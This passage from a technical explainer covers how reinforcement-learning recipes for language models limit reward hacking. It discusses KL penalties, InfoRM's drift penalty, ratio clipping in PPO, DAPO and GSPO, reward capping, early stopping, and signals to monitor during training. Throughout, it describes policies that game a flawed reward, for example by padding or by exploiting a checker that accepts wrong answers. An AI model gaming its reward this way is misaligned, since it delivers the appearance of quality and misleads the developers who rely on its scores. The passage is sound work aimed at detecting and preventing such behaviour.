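$$\Delta\,p(1-p)\,\big[1-\gamma\,\Delta\,p(1-p)(1-2p)\big]$$

The bracket is below 1 when the hack is in the minority and above 1 when it is in the majority. With $\Delta=3$ and $\gamma=1$, the regulariser slows the hack's growth by 29% at $p=0.2$ and speeds it up by 29% at $p=0.8$. It has the same effect on an honest answer with the same lead, so in this example the method can delay a hack but can't distinguish it from an improvement. The method might work better on a real network if hacks do lie on sharper peaks.

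Moya and colleagues observed a failure of this kind when they trained a small neural network on a one-step decision task with a checker that accepted some wrong responses. Training raised the probability of hacks both with and without gradient regularisation. This fits their theorem about corrections that use only the policy and the checker. An experiment on a toy network provides little evidence about how often the problem arises in language models, but it does show that flatness is not a general test of correctness.

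Their audit-based correction did work on a small language model. The task was to replace digits according to given rules, and the checker tested only the last two digits. After training with plain GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of responses, but only 2.2% were correct. Auditing a quarter of the accepted responses raised the share of correct responses to 95.2%.

### Measuring drift inside the reward model

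KL penalties measure drift by token probabilities, so they can penalise a harmless change of wording as much as a new exploit. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) instead measures drift in the reward model's internal representation. Its reward model, InfoRM, compresses each response into a short vector before scoring it. Training rewards vectors that predict people's preferences and penalises vectors that carry other information about the text, which should filter out irrelevant features.

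The compression made hacks stand out. Using GPT-4 to label excessive caution, off-topic answers and repetitive text as hacks, Miao and colleagues found that hacked responses lay far from those of the fine-tuned starting model. They saw this with four language models on 15 datasets, but not in the representation of an ordinary reward model. Their penalty, IBL, subtracts this distance from the score:

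$$r'(x,y)=r_\phi(x,y)-\kappa\sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}$$

Here $h$ is the response's vector, $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the starting model's vectors, and $\kappa$ sets the strength. The formula, known as the Mahalanobis distance, gives more weight to deviations in directions where ordinary responses vary little. If the standard deviation is 1 in one direction and 0.2 in another, a shift of 1 gives a distance of 1 along the first and 5 along the second.

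In the running example, suppose the padded summary is at a distance of 5 and the other three are at 1. With $\kappa=0.25$, the scores 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 1.3 become −0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and 0.05. The advantages are then −0.15, +0.05, +0.15 and −0.05, and all four have the correct sign. If the padded summary were also at a distance of 1, subtracting the group mean would cancel the penalty and leave the advantages unchanged. SignCert-PO has a similar weakness because it also relies on hacks having unusual features.

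Miao and colleagues trained InfoRM policies with PPO, using either IBL or a KL penalty, and had GPT-4 compare the two. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that IBL won, tied and lost on two sets of test prompts.

| Model | Helpfulness prompts | Harmlessness prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 57.0 / 30.0 / 13.0 | 30.0 / 45.8 / 24.2 |
| Llama3-8B | 62.4 / 20.8 / 16.8 | 32.0 / 42.0 / 26.0 |
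| Mistral-7B | 50.7 / 33.4 / 15.9 | 33.3 / 39.5 / 27.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.2 / 31.8 / 17.0 | 31.6 / 40.9 / 27.5 |

IBL won by 34 to 46 points on helpfulness but by only 4 to 6 on harmlessness, where Miao and colleagues report that hacking is more common. Its main advantage over a KL penalty therefore seems to be leaving more room for real improvement. Some penalty was still necessary. On harmlessness prompts with Qwen, InfoRM without a penalty won only 29.7% of its comparisons with an ordinary reward model plus a KL penalty, and lost 37.8%.

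They also propose using the share of responses at an improbably large distance as a warning signal for hacking. In runs with an ordinary reward model, this share stayed low at first and then rose sharply. The signal is less informative about policies trained with IBL, because IBL directly penalises the distance it measures. Such a policy could learn exploits that InfoRM does not place at an unusually large distance, and only an independent check of the responses would reveal them.

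## Clipping, reward scaling and the settings used in practice

KL penalties, reference resets and gradient regularisation all influence which policy training produces. Training code also sets simpler limits on the size of each update, the range of the rewards and the length of the run. Developers added most of these limits to keep training stable, and their effect on reward hacking is often incidental.

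### What ratio clipping limits

PPO and GRPO often take several gradient steps on one batch of responses, and Lambert gives one to four as common practice. From the second step onwards, the policy differs from the model that generated the batch. PPO measures the difference at each token with the importance weight $w_t=\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)/\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid s_t)$ and maximises

$$\min\big(w_t\hat A_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(w_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)$$

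The clip function sets a weight outside the range to the nearest endpoint. With the usual $\varepsilon$ of 0.2, a token with a positive advantage has no gradient once it is more than 1.2 times as likely as under the sampling model, and a token with a negative advantage has none once it is less than 0.8 times as likely. Clipping has no effect in other cases, so a token whose probability has moved against the sign of its advantage keeps its full gradient.

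At the first step on a fresh batch, every importance weight is 1, so ratio clipping has no effect. The experiments in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* take only one step per batch, so clipping never affects their updates.

The limit also moves with the policy, because the next batch comes from the updated model and all weights start again at 1. The table shows how likely a token can become if its probability starts at 0.1% and rises by the maximum allowed on every batch.

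| Batches | Upper limit of 1.2 | Upper limit of 1.28 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12% | 0.13% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 25 | 9.5% | 48% |
| 35 | 59% | almost 100% |

In practice the clipping limit is looser, because one step can overshoot it and AdamW keeps moving the policy after the gradient has vanished. The limit also applies to each token rather than to the whole response, so if all 200 tokens of a response become 1.2 times as likely, the response becomes about $7\times10^{15}$ times as likely.

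Ratio clipping subtracts nothing from the reward, but a KL penalty grows as the policy moves away from the reference model. After 35 batches in the 1.2 column, the token's log ratio to the reference model is 6.4. At $\beta=0.05$, a k1 penalty in the reward then subtracts 0.32 each time the token appears.

Without a KL penalty, clipping still lets the policy move far from the reference model. In their regret-optimisation experiments, Wang and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters against a learned reward model, using clipping but no KL penalty. Gold reward peaked at a KL divergence of about 27 nats with PPO and 39 with GRPO. A divergence of 27 nats is enough for a behaviour found in one of 500 billion reference responses to appear in every response from the trained model. Ratio clipping therefore protects against unstable updates and slows reward hacking, but doesn't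 prevent it.

### DAPO's higher upper limit

*DAPO* (2025), a paper from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, raises the upper limit on the ratio from 1.2 to 1.28 and keeps the lower one at 0.8, because the upper limit mainly restrains rare tokens. With a limit of 1.2, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%, while a token at 90% can rise all the way to 100%. In the paper's runs, the tokens that hit the upper limit had an average probability below 20%.

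With equal upper and lower clipping limits, the policy's entropy (the randomness of its next-token choices) fell quickly, and some groups contained nearly identical responses. Raising the upper limit slowed this. The paper keeps the lower limit unchanged because loosening it would let training push the probability of rare tokens to zero.

DAPO takes 16 gradient steps per batch, so clipping matters more there than in most recipes. DAPO added its changes to GRPO one at a time, training a 32-billion-parameter model with a reward of +1 for a correct maths answer and −1 otherwise.

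| Training method | Accuracy on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30% |
| + ignoring truncated responses | 36% |
| + higher upper limit | 38% |
| + gradual length penalty | 41% |
| + averaging over all tokens | 42% |
| + filtering groups with equal rewards | 50% |

Each gain in the table depends on the changes listed above it, so the table doesn't rank the changes. In *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, Liu and colleagues varied the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.32 above 1. For instruction-tuned models, the best value was 0.32 at 4 billion parameters and 0.28 at 8 billion. For base models, a higher limit had little effect on entropy and could lower accuracy.

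With the limit at 1.2, clipping mostly affected connectives such as "therefore", "if" and "but", which often start a new line of reasoning. At 1.28, it mostly affected common words such as "is" and "the".

These experiments used maths rewards and measured accuracy and stability. For a flawed reward, the formula suggests that a higher clipping limit would have mixed effects. It would let the first token of a rare exploit gain probability as fast as the first token of a good new idea, but it would also make the groups more varied, so they would contain more responses that don't exploit the reward.

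### Sequence-level and weight clipping

GSPO uses one weight for the whole response, the geometric mean of its token weights:

$$w(y)=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/T}$$

Suppose one token in a response of 100 tokens has a weight of 3 and the others have a weight of 1. With an upper limit of 1.2, PPO removes that token's gradient if the advantage is positive. GSPO uses the geometric mean of the token weights, $3^{1/100}=1.011$, so the same limit would leave every token's gradient in place. Useful limits for GSPO therefore have to be much closer to 1 than PPO's. When a response exceeds the limit in GSPO, all its tokens lose their gradient.

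CISPO caps the importance weight but keeps the gradient. With a cap of 1.28 and an advantage of +1, a token whose weight is 3 still contributes a gradient scaled by 1.28, while PPO's clipping reduces its gradient to zero. CISPO therefore limits how much one sample can count, but a token's probability can keep rising on the same batch. Lambert explains that CISPO addresses unstable importance weights in large models, especially mixture-of-experts models, which activate only part of the network for each token.

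Newer methods measure the gap between the model being trained and the one generating the samples. Lambert's *Lecture 10* describes one of them, DPPO, which ignores tokens whose probabilities under the two models differ too much. A token that goes from 0.001% to 0.01% has a ratio of 10 but a difference of only 0.009 percentage points, while a token that goes from 50% to 60% has a ratio of only 1.2 but a difference of 10 points. Measuring the difference avoids overreacting to rare tokens, but it also restricts a rare exploit less at the start.

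These methods address a source of instability. In TMax, a recipe for command-line agents that Lambert helped develop, training was stable when tasks took fewer than five turns and became less stable beyond ten. But like PPO's clipping, these methods compare the policy with a sampling model that is updated along with it, so they don't limit the policy's total drift.

### Whitening, capping and shaping the reward

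Whitening subtracts the batch mean from the scores and divides them by the batch's standard deviation $s$. It keeps the order of the scores and their relative gaps, so it can't turn a hack's positive advantage into a negative one within a group. But it can change the strength of the KL penalty. If the code whitens the scores before subtracting the penalty, the effective coefficient is $\beta s$, just as it is $\beta\sigma_G$ in the original GRPO. With $\beta=0.05$, it is 0.1 when $s=2$ and 0.025 when $s=0.5$, so the penalty weakens as scores converge, even if $\beta$ is fixed. Whitening after subtracting the penalty avoids this. The evidence for whitening concerns stability. Liu and colleagues found that normalising over the whole batch gave steadier improvement when rewards had a larger scale.

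Capping replaces every score above a chosen value with that value. A sigmoid, $\sigma(r-r_0)$, instead converts the score $r$ into the Bradley-Terry probability that people prefer the response over a reference answer with score $r_0$. The table shows the four summaries' Dr. GRPO advantages under each method, with a cap of 0.5 and $r_0=0.5$.

| Response | True advantage | Raw score | Capped | Sigmoid |
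|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.1 | −0.40 | −0.20 | −0.10 |
| 2 | +0.1 | −0.20 | 0 | −0.05 |
| 3 | +0.2 | −0.10 | +0.10 | −0.02 |
| 4 (hack) | −0.2 | +0.70 | +0.10 | +0.17 |

The cap lowers the hack's reward to that of the best honest summary, but can't lower it further. The sigmoid hardly changes the relative spacing of the rewards, because it is nearly a straight line over this range. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the hack's advantage is 1.67 with or without the sigmoid, and 0.82 with the cap.

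The sigmoid matters more for extreme scores. Raising a response's lead over the reference answer from 3 to 6 adds only 0.045 to the shaped reward, so the policy gains little from pushing an exploit further or from making real improvements at that level. Any bounded reward also rules out the heavy-tailed failure that Kwa and colleagues describe.

In the closest experiment, Li and colleagues used a frozen critic as the reward, and converting its score to pass or fail prevented the late fall in accuracy. This supports the idea that removing the reward for ever higher scores reduces over-optimisation, although a pass-or-fail threshold is a much cruder change than a sigmoid.

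DAPO's length penalty is also bounded. It subtracts nothing from the reward for a response of up to 16,384 tokens, 0.5 for one of 18,432, and 1 for one of 20,480 or more. The gradual increase is meant to avoid abruptly punishing sound reasoning that runs too long. DAPO first tried leaving truncated responses out of the loss, which gave the gain from 30% to 36%.

Liu and colleagues found that leaving out overlong responses clearly helped when the limit was about 8,000 tokens, but helped much less when it was 20,000. At the higher limit, many of the overlong responses were repetitive text that never ended.

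With a learned reward, ignoring truncated responses is riskier, because the policy then receives no penalty for endless text. Scoring them is also risky, since a reward model can score unfinished answers unpredictably. Lambert recommends scoring only responses that end properly and giving the others a fixed penalty.

### Filtering groups with equal rewards

DAPO discards groups whose responses all receive the same reward and keeps sampling until every group in the batch contains both right and wrong answers. If the policy solves a problem 99% of the time, a group of 16 responses contains both only 15% of the time, so it takes about seven groups on average to get a useful one. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO for LLM* (2025) warns about this extra computation. The DAPO paper argues that the longest responses usually determine the generation time anyway, and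 reports that training reached the same accuracy sooner with filtering.

The filter keeps groups in which the checker is wrong about an answer. If the policy can't solve a problem but the checker wrongly accepts 1% of its answers, about 15% of groups contain an accepted answer, and the filter keeps only those groups. The batch then contains more groups that reinforce the exploit. Groups with rare honest successes increase by the same factor, so the filter can speed up learning of both without favouring either.

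When the KL penalty is in the loss, filtering out groups with equal rewards also weakens the penalty, because those groups still produce a KL gradient that pulls the policy towards the reference model. This applies to ordinary GRPO with the filter added, but not to DAPO, which has no KL penalty.

DAPO's filter, which is meant to improve efficiency and stability, has almost no effect in RLHF because preference scores rarely tie. Dropping groups whose score spread is smaller than the reward model's noise would address the near-tie problem by limiting the effect of reward errors.

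### Adjusting β to reach a target KL divergence

Choosing $\beta$ in advance is difficult because the same value allows different amounts of drift in different runs. The first RLHF paper on language models, from 2019, instead set a target KL divergence and adjusted $\beta$ during training. Lambert gives the rule, in which $D_t$ is the current KL divergence and $D^*$ the target:

$$\beta_{t+1}=\big(1+0.1\,\operatorname{clip}(e_t,\,-0.2,\,0.2)\big)\,\beta_t,\qquad e_t=\frac{D_t}{D^*}-1$$

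If the target KL is 10 nats and the policy's KL is 20, the error is 1, which the clip reduces to 0.2, and $\beta$ rises by 2%. At that rate, doubling $\beta$ takes 35 updates, so an exploit that spreads quickly can become well established before the penalty is large enough to curb it. The original PPO paper describes an older variant that reacts faster because it doubles or halves the coefficient.

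The controller brings runs with different random seeds to about the same final KL divergence, so their results are easier to compare. It is the only stabiliser in this section that directly controls total drift.

An adaptive KL controller also keeps lowering $\beta$ while the KL divergence is below its target, even if the policy stayed close to the reference model because it had run out of real improvements. Any further drift may then come from exploiting the reward model.

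The right KL target also depends on the training method. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, PPO and GRPO used the same proxy reward model, but gold reward peaked at a 43% higher KL divergence with GRPO than with PPO. A target set from one method's peak could stop training with the other too early or too late.

KL controllers have become less common. TRL, a widely used training library, had one in version 0.11.4 and later removed it. Lambert describes current practice as using a small fixed $\beta$ or no KL penalty.

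### Early stopping

Early stopping limits reward hacking by ending the run before true reward has fallen far, or by choosing an earlier checkpoint. The proxy reward usually keeps rising after true reward starts to fall, so it can't be used to decide when to stop. Wang and colleagues recorded the proxy and gold rewards at the point where gold reward peaked. The figures are gains over the initial model, averaged over five runs.

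| Method | Gold reward at its peak | Proxy reward at that point | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret optimisation | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 39 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27 |
| UWO | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36 |
| BSPO | 0.96 | 2.83 | 42 |
| InfoRM | 0.87 | 2.90 | 45 |

Of these six methods, InfoRM had the highest proxy reward and the lowest gold reward, so proxy reward would have been as misleading for choosing a method as for deciding when to stop. The gold and proxy models may use different scales, so the differences within each column are more informative than the gap between the two.

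The best evidence for early stopping comes from the SignCert-PO experiments, where stopping the Dr. GRPO run with Pythia 1B at the right checkpoint would have avoided a 35-point drop in win rate. Avoiding the full drop would require using the gold model to pick exactly the best checkpoint.

In practice, a held-out judge replaces the gold model. It must not be used in training, and it shouldn't share the reward model's weaknesses. If both give longer answers higher scores, for example, the judge will rate highly the checkpoints that have learned to pad.

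Choosing the best of many checkpoints also favours lucky results. With 500 comparisons per checkpoint, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 points. If 20 checkpoints are equally good and their errors are independent, the one with the highest win rate will appear about 4 points better than it is. The final measurement requires new prompts and preferably a different judge.

### What published recipes use

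The table below compares InstructGPT with more recent recipes. The settings for GLM-5 and Kimi K3 come from Lambert's lecture, and those for Olmo 3 from *GRPO++*, Cameron Wolfe's guide to training with GRPO. Dashes mark settings that these summaries don't give.

| Recipe | Reward or tasks | Advantage | KL penalty | Limit on each update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | Preference reward model | Critic | In the reward | Token ratio, equal limits |
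| DAPO (2025) | Exact answer check | Group mean and standard deviation | None | Token ratio, 0.8 to 1.28 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) | Maths, agent tasks and general requests | Group mean | Importance-weighted k3 in the loss, β set by domain | Token ratio |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | Maths, code, instructions and general chat | Groups of eight | None | – |
| GLM-5 (2026) | Agent tasks | – | None | Ignores tokens that differ too much from the sampling model |
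| Kimi K3 (2026) | Agent tasks | – | None, and no reference model | Ignores tokens outside a range of log ratios |

The open-instruct library uses a fixed $\beta$ of 0.05 in the loss. The strength of the KL penalty also depends on the KL formula, where the penalty is applied and the scale of the advantages, so a $\beta$ value is hard to interpret without them.

The table doesn't show a complete switch from one method to another. *UloRL* (2025), a recipe for very long reasoning, adopts DAPO's filtering, token averaging and removal of the KL penalty together. Ackermann and colleagues cite GLM-4.5 and Olmo as recipes without a KL penalty, but say a 2025 paper from the Kimi team kept it for stability. Lambert says Kimi's recipes from K2 to K3 have no KL penalty.

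### Why recipes dropped the KL penalty

The DAPO paper argues that RLHF should adjust a model's behaviour without moving it far from where it started, whereas a model learning long reasoning has to move far. A KL penalty would hinder that learning, but this alone doesn't make it safe to remove the penalty. Removing it is safe because the paper also uses an exact answer check instead of a reward model, since reward models are prone to hacking. Lambert says explicitly that checkable rewards are much less prone to over-optimisation.

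There are also practical reasons to drop the KL penalty. Without it, training doesn't need to run a reference model. The GLM-5 team removed the penalty to speed up improvement. For TMax, a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe set $\beta$ to zero.

The argument for omitting the KL penalty is weaker when the reward is learned. In Ackermann and colleagues' runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, omitting the penalty made almost no difference when the reward came from an exact maths check. It caused accuracy to collapse with a language-model judge, and it lowered the win rate by about six points with a preference reward model on AlpacaFarm.

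In the same AlpacaFarm experiments, gradient regularisation did better than the KL penalty, so the KL penalty isn't necessarily required with a learned reward. Training still needs some way to prevent or detect over-optimisation, and ratio clipping is a poor substitute, since Wang and colleagues' PPO and GRPO runs over-optimised even with clipping.

Yoon and colleagues' constraint checks were exact, but the policy still exploited what they left out. The case for dropping the KL penalty is therefore strongest when the check covers nearly everything the developer wants. Olmo 3's training mix includes general chat, where no exact check of quality exists, so the argument that reliable checks make the penalty unnecessary doesn't apply to that part.

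### Signals to watch during training

The most useful comparison is between the proxy reward and quality scores from an independent judge that isn't used in training. A rising proxy reward with flat or falling judge scores suggests over-optimisation, although ordinary overfitting to the training prompts can look the same. Measuring both on new prompts helps to tell them apart. If the proxy reward is high there too while the judge's scores fall, the policy has learned an exploit that generalises.

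KL divergence is worth recording even when the training objective has no KL penalty. Wang and colleagues give a reason in the form of a bound. Let $h(y)$ be the size of the reward model's error on response $y$. For any $\lambda>0$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[h]\le\frac{1}{\lambda}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\Vert\pi_{\text{ref}})+\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{\lambda h}\big]\Big]$$

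If the last term is 0.5 at $\lambda=2$, the average error is at most 0.75 at a KL divergence of 1 nat and at most 5.25 at 10 nats. The actual error may be smaller. Wang and colleagues use this idea to make their method rely less on the reward as the policy drifts.

No single KL value can serve as a warning threshold, since the peaks in their table range from 27 to 45 nats. Lambert treats a very large value as a likely sign of a bug or a broken model. He also describes a healthy run without a penalty, in which the reward of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model rose over about a million responses while its KL divergence rose and then fluctuated.

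A rising gradient norm can be an early warning of reward hacking, since the norm rose as hacking began in Ackermann and colleagues' run with a judge. A low norm does not rule out hacking, because a policy that has collapsed onto one exploit also has no gradient.

Response length should be read alongside accuracy. Wolfe expects length to rise when a model learns to reason, but treats excessive length as a symptom of a faulty set-up. DAPO judges runs by length and validation accuracy together. It also favors a slow rise in entropy, since very low entropy means the policy has stopped exploring and very high entropy can mean it is producing gibberish.

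The spread of rewards within groups shows how much information the updates still contain. In DAPO's maths runs, the share of problems with only correct answers kept growing, so fewer groups contributed to the gradient. With a preference reward model, groups keep contributing even after the real differences between responses have gone, and once the spread falls to about the size of the reward model's noise, GRPO's updates mostly reinforce that noise. Reading a few responses from such groups shows whether they are all good or all use the same exploit.
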